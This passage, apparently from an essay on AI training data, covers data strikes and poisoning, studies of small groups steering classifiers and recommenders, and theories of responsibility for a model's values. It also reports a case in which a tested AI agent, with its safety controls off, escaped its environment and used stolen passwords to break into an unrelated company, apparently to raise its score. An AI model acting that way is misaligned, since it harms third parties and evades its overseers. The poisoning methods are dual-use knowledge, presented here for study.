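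Hardt also assumes that the human writing stays the same from round to round. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that it doesn't, because people who write with a model's help move towards the model's opinions. A developer who collects "fresh" posts from the web may also be collecting some of the last model's influence.

Models can pass on preferences through text unrelated to those preferences. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the second model was built on a different base model. The preference came from a person's instruction, but nobody could have found it by reading the numbers.

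When a model rates answers, someone has usually written down what it should look for. Claude, for example, ranks possible answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote. How the rating model interprets those instructions depends on its earlier training on human text and ratings. Researchers could test whether the instructions or the rating model matters more by changing each while keeping the other fixed. The choice of rating model can make a difference, as it did when Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same political answers.

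A Go program that misjudges a position will eventually lose a game because of it, whereas a model that rates political answers can be wrong indefinitely without anything in training correcting it. A developer can check the model's ratings by asking people to rate a sample of the same answers, but must decide which people to ask.

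## What data producers can change by acting together

Developers choose whose text and ratings to collect, but the people who produce the data can choose what to write, what to click on and whether to use a service. One person's choice almost never makes a difference. If a music platform trains on a million playlists, a listener who edits one changes a millionth of the data. A few hundred listeners who all make the same edit may change what the platform recommends.

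A group has influence if its members' actions change how a model behaves, and control if it can decide how the model behaves whatever the company and other users do. Most of the evidence is about influence over one narrow response, such as how often a platform recommends a particular song.

### Data as labour

*A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as activities that produce digital records useful for making money, including both clicking on a search result and writing an encyclopedia article. The paper classifies it along six dimensions.

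| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Do people know that someone is capturing their labour? |
| End-use awareness | Do they know how the data will be used? |
| Collaboration requirement | Does it take several people to produce the data? |
| Openness | Are the data open to the public? |
| Replaceability | Could a company easily get similar data elsewhere? |
| Livelihood overlap | Is producing the data part of people's jobs? |

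People who don't know they are producing data can't bargain by withholding them. Specialists who write up rare diseases are in a stronger position to bargain, because few other people could supply the same text.

Like factory workers, data producers are valuable to a company as a group, although it could usually do without any one of them. This comparison with labour doesn't depend on effort, so it applies to a person searching for a restaurant, even if searching isn't work and the person gets useful results in return.

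Payment might still disappoint most people. If a company shared $1 billion equally among a billion users, each would get a dollar. Li and colleagues also want data producers to have a say in how companies use their data. They discuss data trusts, which would represent a group of producers and decide which uses to permit. They also suggest that governments could require companies to hear from data producers, much as listed companies must hold shareholder meetings.

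### Withholding, altering and redirecting data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can put pressure on a company that depends on their data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data, for example by playing music they dislike. In conscious data contribution, they give data to a competitor they prefer.

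The effect of a strike depends on how much a model gains from extra data, and the gains usually shrink as the data grow. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves a model's error rate. A company that loses 10% of its data will make about 3% more errors, and one that loses half will make about 23% more. If the people who produced that 10% give it to a rival with 1% as much data as the company started with, the rival's data grow elevenfold and its error rate falls by about half. A small group can therefore help a small competitor much more than it can hurt a large company, though the competitor may still lack the money to challenge the company.

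Which data go missing also matters. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 billion weights with and without text from websites whose owners ask AI crawlers to stay away. Leaving this text out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but models trained without text from the major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

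Vincent and colleagues note that a strike nearly always worsens the strikers' own service most, because a recommender with less data about them makes worse recommendations. Poisoning takes more time and skill, may be illegal, and can harm people who rely on the system, for instance to block hate speech or support medical decisions. Contributing data to a competitor is easier, since people can go on using the original service.

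### How large a group needs to be

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a group can achieve by altering its data. In their setup, a fraction α of users agree on a rule for changing their own data, the other users leave theirs unchanged, and the company trains on the combined data.

In the simplest case, the members want a classifier to connect a signal with a particular label. For example, freelancers on a job site might add an inconspicuous mark to their résumés and want the site to label any marked résumé "software developer". The group's success S(α) is the probability that the trained classifier gives the chosen label to a randomly selected résumé once someone has added the mark to it. If members can change both their data and the labels attached to them, then

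S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the largest share of ordinary data that already carries the signal, so a distinctive signal has a small ξ. Δ is the largest amount by which another label's probability exceeds the chosen label's in ordinary data that carries the signal. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

The formula gives a minimum, so a group may do better. The table shows this minimum for an ideal classifier (ε = 0) and the strongest possible competition (Δ = 1).

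| Share of ordinary data with the signal | Group of 0.1% | Group of 0.5% | Group of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 1% |

An ideal classifier gives a marked résumé the most common label among the marked résumés in its training data. The group therefore only has to outnumber the other people whose résumés carry the mark, and there may be very few of them. A worse classifier weakens the guarantee. If ε is 0.05, every figure falls by about 5 percentage points.

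Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. When they changed both text and labels, they consistently got the label they wanted with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But freelancers often can't choose their own labels. When the researchers changed only the text, they needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, which was between 1% and 5% of all the data. Even then, the model usually listed the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

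This gives the group control over how the model treats one mark, and the model's other predictions could stay the same. For some simple kinds of model, Hardt and colleagues also calculated what share of users would be enough to produce any weights the group wanted. Half of all users are enough if the group's altered data pull the training towards those weights as hard as everyone else's data pull it away, and a tenth are enough if the group's data pull nine times as hard. But the group would need to know a lot about the model and about other people's data.

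Groups can also try to make a classifier ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive fact about a person. To do this, they need good estimates of how the data look overall, which members can improve by pooling what they know.

### Why people might not join

People who stay out of a group may benefit from its success. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs *c*, that members get a benefit equal to the group's success *S*, and that everyone else gets a share γ of that benefit. A self-interested person joins only if *S* − *c* is greater than γ*S*, which means that

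*S* > *c*/(1 − γ).

If the burden of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get 60% of the benefit, the group's success must exceed 0.5 before joining is worthwhile. Until then, someone has to subsidise the members or persuade them to join for other reasons. If outsiders get the full benefit, joining is never worthwhile, however large the group becomes. So it is easier to organise people around a private advantage, such as a mark that helps only members' résumés, than around a fairer model for everybody.

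### Adding one song to a playlist

Fans of a little-known musician may be willing to help without expecting much in return. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulated fans who each added the same new song to a playlist and coordinated where in the playlist to put it. The simulation used a recommendation model published by the streaming service Deezer and a million playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017.

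The researchers divided the share of playlists for which the model recommended the song by the share of training playlists that contained it. A result of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal. The highest result was about 25, about 40 times that of an average song with the same number of appearances. The paper gives the size of this group as 60 playlists in one place and 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250, in another.

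Fans achieved more by coordinating than by putting the song in random positions. With 0.02% of the playlists, coordinated fans achieved a result of about 23, while the others achieved nothing. With 0.1%, the results were about 16 and 3.

If 0.025% of playlists contain the song and the model recommends it at 25 times that rate, the song is still recommended for only about 0.6% of playlists. That could matter a great deal to an unknown musician, and it would hardly change what most people hear. The song seldom displaced a relevant recommendation, and no particular artist lost much. But the experiment used old data, and nobody at a streaming service was trying to stop the effort.

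### Mistakes and rival groups

Real groups make mistakes. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong mark. With 0.5% of the data, the group's success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members got both the mark and the label wrong. Mistakes in the mark alone reduced success much less.

A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. With 20,000 training résumés, the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 wrong ones, and the larger had about 60 correct and 40 wrong. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, so the wrong ones must have counteracted the correct ones. An organiser may achieve more by explaining the instructions clearly than by recruiting more people.

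Rival groups can cause similar trouble. Karan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two groups used the same signal for different labels, and both did much worse. In one case, two groups with different signals also made each other less effective, perhaps because the model treated the signals as similar.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the mathematics to any number of groups. They imagine a city that uses a classifier to recommend one climate measure for each neighbourhood, while residents' associations try to steer it towards the measures they think they need. With an ideal classifier, other groups reduce a group's guaranteed success by up to

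overlap × (share of users in groups with different aims) / (the group's own share of users),

where the overlap is the largest share of another group's altered data that carries this group's signal. Suppose an association has 1% of users, groups with other aims have 2%, and the overlap is 10%. The guarantee falls by 0.1 × 2/1, or 20 percentage points. If half of those other users adopted the association's aim, it would fall by only 10.

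A group of data producers rarely has full knowledge of the other groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees about the effect of a group's action that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. The paper confirms that these guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US Census data. Such estimates are useful because people may run risks by altering their data and need to judge the likely effect before they act, as *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* points out.

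### How companies can resist

Companies can look for altered data and remove them. Vincent and colleagues observe that if a company succeeds, poisoning becomes an ordinary data strike, because the company has only lost some data. Battiloro and colleagues cite research on differentially private training, a privacy protection that can also hinder collective action because it limits how much any one person's data can affect a model.

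A strike affects new data much more than old data. Companies already hold years of people's writing and clicks, and even if they delete a person's records, a model trained on those records may remain in use. Regulators can sometimes make a company delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. But old data go out of date, so strikers have more power over a service that needs current news than over one that only needs examples of grammatical writing.

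Developers can also replace some human work with text from other models, as Olmo 3's did. This weakens the bargaining position of people who write routine demonstrations. Such text is less able to replace reports of new events or discoveries, because a model can't produce them unless someone first supplies the facts.

### Whom a small group represents

The power of small groups is also a reason to worry about them. If a hundred freelancers change how a site processes résumés without asking the other freelancers, some of the others may lose work to less skilled people. Vincent and colleagues note that the people best able to poison data are machine learning researchers and others with strong technical skills, who are already relatively privileged. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists, or anyone who controls many playlists, could use the same methods as an unknown musician's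 fans. Governments can do something similar on a larger scale, as the state-scripted news in Chinese training text shows.

Minorities often have to organise because the majority ignores them, so a group's small size doesn't make its cause wrong. But its success shows only that it coordinated well. A group that claims to speak for all of a platform's workers needs other evidence of their support, such as a vote.

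### Contracts, licences and consent

Trade unions can hold votes on joint action, and they bargain openly. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how film and television studios use AI in writing. It didn't win a ban on using writers' material to train AI; the contract only reserves the guild's right to argue that the agreement or the law forbids this. The writers were in a strong position because the studios needed new scripts and already negotiated with the guild, advantages that people who post on a public forum usually lack.

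Licences can give individuals a choice. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book to let a technology company train on their work for three years, and they could refuse. Authors can also go to court together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, to settle a class action over copies from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under American copyright law. The settlement paid for past copying and gave authors no say over future models.

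Website owners can use robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2024, these restrictions grew to cover about 5% of the text in C4, Google's collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from C4's most important and best-maintained sources. The effect resembles a data strike, though without an organiser. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI commit to obeying these files. Really Simple Licensing, a newer standard first released in full in December 2025, also lets a site state its price. Neither kind of file can stop a crawler that ignores it.

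By the start of 2026, publishers and platforms had several ways to refuse to let text be used for training, or to charge for it, but the people who wrote the text often had none. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Reddit's users, who wrote the posts, had no vote on the deal.

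## Who is responsible for the values a model encodes

It would be odd if nobody had to answer for what a model learns from Reddit posts, even though it would also be odd to blame the users who wrote them. Suppose the newspaper's comment filter hides harmless comments in a regional dialect far more often than other harmless comments. When a reader complains, the editor says the software learned this from its training data. The software company points to the annotators' labels, the annotators point to the written guide, and the guide's author points to the manager who approved it. All of them may be telling the truth, and the reader still doesn't know who should explain, apologise or fix the filter.

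### What "responsible" can mean

Anything that helped bring about an outcome, including a storm or a piece of software, is causally responsible for it. Causing an outcome is not enough to deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three usual conditions for blame: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and a free choice.

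A role also brings duties, which exist before anything goes wrong. Someone writing a labelling guide, for example, ought to think about cases that will confuse annotators. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay compensation or a fine, sometimes even if they were not at fault. Finally, someone can be responsible for putting things right. An editor who joined the newspaper yesterday did not cause the problem with the filter, but fixing it may now be her job.

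*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that debates about AI often conflate different meanings of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame for a wrong diagnosis, a doctor may owe the patient an explanation and be unable to give one because the software is too opaque.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame for what they do. He reasoned that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts, and that nobody who builds or runs a learning machine has enough control or knowledge. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

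One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer wrote a suitable algorithm, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and adds that users can't predict what an agent will do even though they gave it the task.

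Most people would agree that blame requires some control and knowledge, but people also deserve blame for things they didn't know and should have found out. A landlord who never has the boiler checked can't plead ignorance when it leaks gas. The people in Matthias's examples did their work properly, so the examples have little bearing on careless developers.

Whether developers know enough to be responsible for a model's errors depends on whether they need to predict each error or only the error rate. Suppose the newspaper receives 10,000 harmless comments a day, and tests show that the filter wrongly hides 2% of them. The team can't predict which comments the filter will hide tomorrow, but it can predict that there will be about 200. Matthias replied that such statistics are "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That is true, but we still expect a drug company to consider side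 effects even though it can't predict which patients will have them.

His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A comment filter's weights usually stay fixed between rounds of training, so the team can test the exact version it will release. But no test can cover every possible input. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that a single full-length prompt to GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 different forms.

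Some effects of training are also very hard to predict. Nobody would have expected a model trained to prefer certain sports teams to become more supportive of gun rights. But once researchers publish a result like that, other developers know that narrow training can shift a model's politics, and they can measure its stances before and after training, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as more such results are published.

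### Answering for the decision to use it

A common reply to Matthias is that people who choose to release a system they can't predict are responsible for that choice. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a well-known case in which a commander switches on an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. The commander did not control the weapon's choice of target, but could have left it switched off. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly think a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

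Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses how many sides it has and whether it is fair, but not how it will land. If the same number coming up five times in a row would hurt someone, the manufacturer can work out that this will happen about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls, and can warn people or change the design. Because the results are random, Hilbert holds the manufacturer responsible for the design that made results of that kind likely, rather than for the particular result.

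In one of his cases, people testing an AI agent's hacking skills had switched off its safety controls to measure what it could do. The agent escaped from the test environment and used stolen passwords to break into an unrelated company, apparently to get a higher score. It took about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Nobody told it to attack that company, but people had chosen its goal and decided to switch off the controls.

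This reply doesn't show that somebody always deserves blame. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) compares a mistake by medical AI to an allergic reaction that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The doctor's choice to prescribe the drug was still a good one. Likewise, a manager might test a filter carefully on several dialects, find no problem, and release it a month before a harmless new slang word starts to trigger it. Her choice was reasonable, so she doesn't deserve blame for the result.

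The gap is much smaller than Matthias thought, but some of it remains. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept what is left. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and we don't think morality has broken down when this happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, while people still disagree about what reasonable care with AI would be. They also worry that if engineers set the standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody did anything wrong when the public would disagree.

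Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is no responsibility gap even here, because people can owe an answer for harm that wasn't their fault. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous to call it bad luck and walk away. The parents can ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

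Under Kiener's account, a reader whose comments keep disappearing is entitled to ask for an explanation. She probably wants that explanation and a working filter more than she wants someone to punish. A person who does want someone to punish will still find the account incomplete.

### Many hands

Matthias's gap could arise with only one programmer. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is to blame. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed mechanical safety devices, tested the machine poorly and been slow to believe reports from hospitals.

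In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues update Nissenbaum's earlier argument. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they hold that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it. When many people contribute to a system, it is harder to find the cause of a harm. Calling errors "bugs" makes them seem unavoidable, so the fault is harder to see. People also blame the computer itself, and software companies use their terms of service to keep ownership of a program while refusing liability for it.

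Small oversights are enough to produce the biased comment filter. Suppose 500 of the newspaper's 10,000 harmless comments a day are in the dialect.

| | Harmless comments | Wrongly hidden | Share wrongly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 500 | 105 | 21% |
| All others | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The guide's author didn't mention dialects because the client hadn't asked about them. The person who hired the annotators chose people from one city because they were available at short notice. The engineer reported the overall figure of 2%, as is usual, and the manager thought it was good. Each could have found the problem, and each had some reason to think someone else would have checked.

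*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes cases where nobody is responsible from cases where somebody is but we don't know who. Most failures with many contributors seem to be of the second kind, which is not a gap in Matthias's sense. Better records of who wrote the instructions and who did the labelling would help identify who is responsible, but developers publish little of this information.

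Kiener thinks that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. In his view, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death. If it took both bullets, each is still answerable for the whole death, because nobody can cause half a death. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but doesn't remove that duty.

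It isn't practical to demand answers from hundreds of people, but Kiener thinks that picking a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can solve this by volunteering to answer. Cooper and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who has to answer, for what, to whom and under what circumstances. The person chosen need not be at fault, and might be the head of the organisation or whoever can best explain the system. The newspaper could, for example, name an editor who must reply to every complaint about the filter within a week.

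There is reason to hold the manager who approves a system responsible for the values it encodes. She can ask everyone else involved for their records, which an annotator can't do, and she can turn the system off.

### Contributions too small to notice

A language model trains on text by so many people that each one's contribution is almost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button, and each button slightly increases the current on all of a thousand victims. Each torturer could say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse, but together the buttons cause terrible pain. Parfit thought that they all act very wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

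Shelly Kagan proposed a different explanation in 2011, arguing that if a thousand steps take someone from no pain to agony, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. Suppose that every thousandth sneering post about a dialect makes a chatbot give a thousand more sneering answers, and that the other posts have no effect. Any one post has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a thousand, so its expected effect is one more sneering answer.

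Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that there may be no such step. A heap of sand differs from a small pile, but no single grain turns one into the other. She later argued that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. On her view, people who write sneering posts can't excuse themselves by saying that one post changes nothing.

Researchers could in principle retrain a model without a particular post and compare the two versions. In practice, the random starting weights would probably make far more difference than the post.

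A single annotator can sometimes decide how a comment is labeled. When five randomly chosen annotators vote on a comment that 30% of all annotators would find offensive, each has about a 26% chance of casting the deciding vote because the other four are evenly split. But that label is one of perhaps 100,000 used to train the model.

Parfit's torturers know what the buttons do, and they have no other reason to press them. Someone who joked about a dialect on a forum in 2013 had no idea that a company would train a chatbot on the joke. She may owe something to the people who read it, but Parfit's argument gives no reason to blame her for the chatbot. The argument applies much better to people who flood the web with propaganda to influence models, even if each of them writes only a few pages.

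Most people who post today fall between these extremes. They know in a general way that companies train models on web text, but they are writing to a friend or asking about a broken dishwasher. Knowing this gives them a small extra reason not to write something cruel, but it doesn't mean they should stop writing.

### Responsibility without blame

The political theorist Iris Marion Young asked what responsibility people have when they contribute to an injustice without doing anything wrong by ordinary standards. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, shop managers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules, but together they sustain a system that leaves workers poor and in danger. In her social connection model, everyone who takes part in the system shares responsibility for making it more just. People meet this responsibility through future collective action, and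 having it does not imply that they are guilty of anything.

Young proposed four things to consider when deciding how much a person should do. People with power over the system can change more. People who benefit from it have more resources and can change their habits with less hardship. Those with an interest in changing it, including its victims, should take part, since they often understand the problem best. And people who already belong to an organised group, such as a union or a church, can act together more easily.

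Young thought victims share the responsibility because attempts to help them without their participation would probably go wrong. She didn't mean that they had caused their own misfortune. Even so, a dialect speaker might fairly object to getting extra work because a newspaper bought bad software.

In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum argued that people who ought to act against an injustice but do nothing for ten years seem to deserve blame for those years. Young wanted to avoid blaming people because it makes them defensive, but Nussbaum's objection is hard to answer. A company that learns a filter is biased and leaves it running goes from sharing responsibility to being at fault in the ordinary sense.

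Young's approach also applies only to injustices, so it doesn't cover a value such as a model's preference for short answers over long ones, which nobody needs to organise against.

### Five people who helped to make one filter

Suppose a company made the newspaper's biased comment filter by training a language model on web text and then adapting it to the task. Five people contributed to the filter.

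- An annotator marked dialect comments as abusive because the guide seemed to require it. She had doubts but would have lost pay for an unexpected answer.
- A forum user made jokes about the dialect in 2013, and the company later collected his posts.
- A Wikipedia editor wrote accurate articles about the region, in standard English.
- The guide's author told annotators to ask whether "an average reader" would be offended, and didn't think about dialects.
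- The newspaper's manager saw one overall error rate and approved the filter.

The table applies four theories to each person.

| | Blame, given control and knowledge | Kiener's answerability | Parfit's tiny contributions | Young's shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Little, because of the threat to her pay | Probably, though a short answer is enough | Wrong only if she knew what the labels would do together | Small: little power, some chance to organise |
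| Forum user | None for the filter | Doesn't meet the condition, having had no duty to guard against this | Not wrong on this ground | Very small |
| Wikipedia editor | None | Doesn't meet the condition | Not wrong, as the articles did no harm | Small, but she belongs to an organised community |
| Guide's author | Some, if she should have foreseen the problem | Yes | Doesn't arise, as her contribution is large | Considerable |
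| Manager | Most, if she released it without proper checks | Yes | Doesn't arise | Greatest |

The theories agree about the guide's author and the manager and disagree mainly about the other three. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a duty to guard against the usual risks. If this includes annotators, a woman working for a few cents a task owes the reader an answer. She could say that she followed the guide, had doubts and had no way to report them. That answer would be useful because it would direct the reader to the people who wrote the guide and set the rules for pay.

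But it is doubtful that the annotator has a duty to guard against harm. Such a duty usually comes with some means of preventing the harm, such as the right to raise a concern, and requesters often give annotators no such means. If she had ignored clear instructions to treat dialect fairly because she disliked the people who speak it, she would be much more blameworthy under every theory.

Under the theories of blame, neither the forum user nor the Wikipedia editor is to blame for the filter, and Kiener's condition gives no reason to call them answerable for it. They may still have some responsibility under Young's model alone, because it is based on what people can do next rather than on what they did. The editor's responsibility would be slightly greater, even though her articles were better than the forum user's jokes, because Wikipedia's editors can discuss and adopt a common position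 on how companies use their work.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes another theory, in which the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people can bear responsibility for a machine's actions because they are morally entangled with it, somewhat as parents may feel bound to apologise for a child. The theory fits the company and its designers, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the forum user, who had never heard of the filter.

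### Two objections

Giving responsibility to so many people may help companies avoid it. A firm that says its model reflects "society's biases" spreads the blame to everyone and may then change nothing. But people can share responsibility without sharing it equally. On Kiener's account, the manager remains fully answerable however many people wrote jokes in 2013. On Young's account, the company has far more to do than anyone else because of its power.

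Individuals in a company can use the same excuse. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, describes engineers who say "I'm just an engineer", meaning that other people decide how to use a tool. He replies that engineers who design systems for hiring or policing affect who gets what in society, and that trying to stay out of politics helps to preserve existing arrangements. This reply works well against an engineer who builds a system for a known client and purpose, but less well against someone who improved a general network-training method that thousands of people have used for things she never imagined.

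Others object that calling data producers blameless treats them as if they made no choices of their own. Annotators make judgements, Wikipedia editors argue for weeks about a single word, and people who write for the public choose what to say. Insisting that none of them could ever do wrong would be patronising.

We can excuse people for a particular outcome and still regard them as capable of choosing, as we do with a careful lorry driver who has an accident. The annotator who followed a bad guide made a choice under pressure, and the people who applied the pressure bear more of the blame. Data producers can also do wrong knowingly, for instance by altering data that a hospital relies on.

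Writers who ask for payment because their text made a model useful can also deny responsibility for its prejudices without contradicting themselves. A claim to payment depends on having contributed something valuable, whether or not the writers knew what the buyer would do with it, but blame requires that knowledge. A farmer, for example, can expect payment for barley without being responsible for people who get drunk on the beer made from it.

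### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties for training data on companies, not on people merely for annotating or writing it. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include many programs for sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and predicting whether they will reoffend. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

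Article 10 requires the provider to manage how data are collected, sourced, labelled and cleaned. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that used medical spending in place of medical need would have to state that assumption, which others might then question. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must look for biases likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Other parts of the Act require the provider to document the labelling procedures, the main choices of categories and what the system is designed to optimise.

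A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

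The Act also divides duties among the companies involved in a system. A bank that uses another firm's credit model has lighter duties than the provider, including checking that any input data it controls are suitable. If the bank puts its own name on the model or changes it substantially, it takes over the provider's duties. A provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and help they will give it. These rules reduce the problem of many hands by making one company answer for the finished system, including the parts that others supplied.

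In *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, Attard-Frost and Widder (2024) argue for a wider view than the usual AI supply chain, which shows data moving from the people it describes, through brokers and developers, to users. A value chain also includes what moves in other directions, such as money, knowledge and energy. It would show that Google's money goes to Reddit and not to the people who wrote the posts. Applying Young's model requires this sort of information about who benefits and who has power. But identifying everyone involved doesn't determine what each of them owes.

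### Lawsuits and private rules

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so people often rely on older rules about products, employment and discrimination. Hilbert wants courts to trace a harm back through the decisions that led to it. In his scheme, the developer is liable for the objective and the training, the deploying company for the audience and safeguards, and the user for misuse. The more specifically someone intended a result, the greater their share of the liability. He mentions that human judgements of answers help to train language models, but his table of who may be liable has no row for the people who make those judgements.

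Courts have begun to consider claims against companies other than the one that runs a system. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a judge allowed the claim to continue against Google as well as the chatbot's maker, because Google had allegedly contributed to the underlying technology while knowing the risks. That case was about physical harm to a user, and the connection to a model's values is clearer in hiring. Hilbert cites a system from 2020 that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. The employer could not defend that rule as a neutral technical choice, and the system led the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to act.

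Proving fault is harder when nobody wrote down the rule a system follows. A rejected applicant can't inspect billions of weights, or find out which annotators or documents influenced them. Hilbert discusses two approaches that put the burden of proof on the people who have the records. He proposes that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume the system was defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For harms with many contributors, he points to American laws on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each polluter is liable for its share and must prove any claim that its share should be smaller.

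Rules of this kind make sense only for companies that choose, sell or train on data. They would work badly if applied to everyone who supplied data. A forum user has no records and no lawyer, and proving how little one post contributed would cost far more than any damage it did.

Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that because American lawmakers were reluctant to act, companies should adopt their own codes of conduct and publish statements of their systems' likely impact on people. She also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, since trade secrecy hides many systems from the people they affect.

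Green is sceptical of professional codes of ethics, which are rarely enforceable. He cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers one had no effect on their decisions. Protection for whistleblowers seems more promising, because it gives people who know about a problem a safer way to report it. To help the annotator in the example, this protection would have to cover people who work through online platforms as well as employees.

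Researchers are further from the harm, and Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, proposes holding them responsible for the claims they publish. A paper might report that a model detects false news with 95% accuracy and add that it will reduce moderators' workload. Other researchers usually check only the accuracy. Kou argues that the claim about workload also needs evidence, because such claims persuade people to use the model. Scientists should, in Kou's view, answer for the harm if a claim doesn't hold up. Researchers can meet this duty because it covers their own statements, not everything other people do with their methods.

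### Which values somebody has to answer for

Discrimination laws cover a short list of characteristics, such as race, sex, age and religion. A developer whose hiring model marks down older applicants may have to defend it in court. A regional dialect is usually not on the list, unless it is tied to ethnic origin, and a newspaper's comment filter is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. So the reader in the example may have a good moral complaint but no legal claim.

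Product liability covers safety, and Kou's proposal would cover the truth of researchers' claims. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document what they chose to optimise, which at least lets outsiders see where providers made a judgement, but it doesn't specify how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

Hardly any of these rules apply to a chatbot's opinions about taxes or immigration. China's rules and the US government's terms for buying models do hold companies accountable for political content, but only to a government. A user who thinks a chatbot's answers are slanted can complain to its developer, but the developer does not have to reply.
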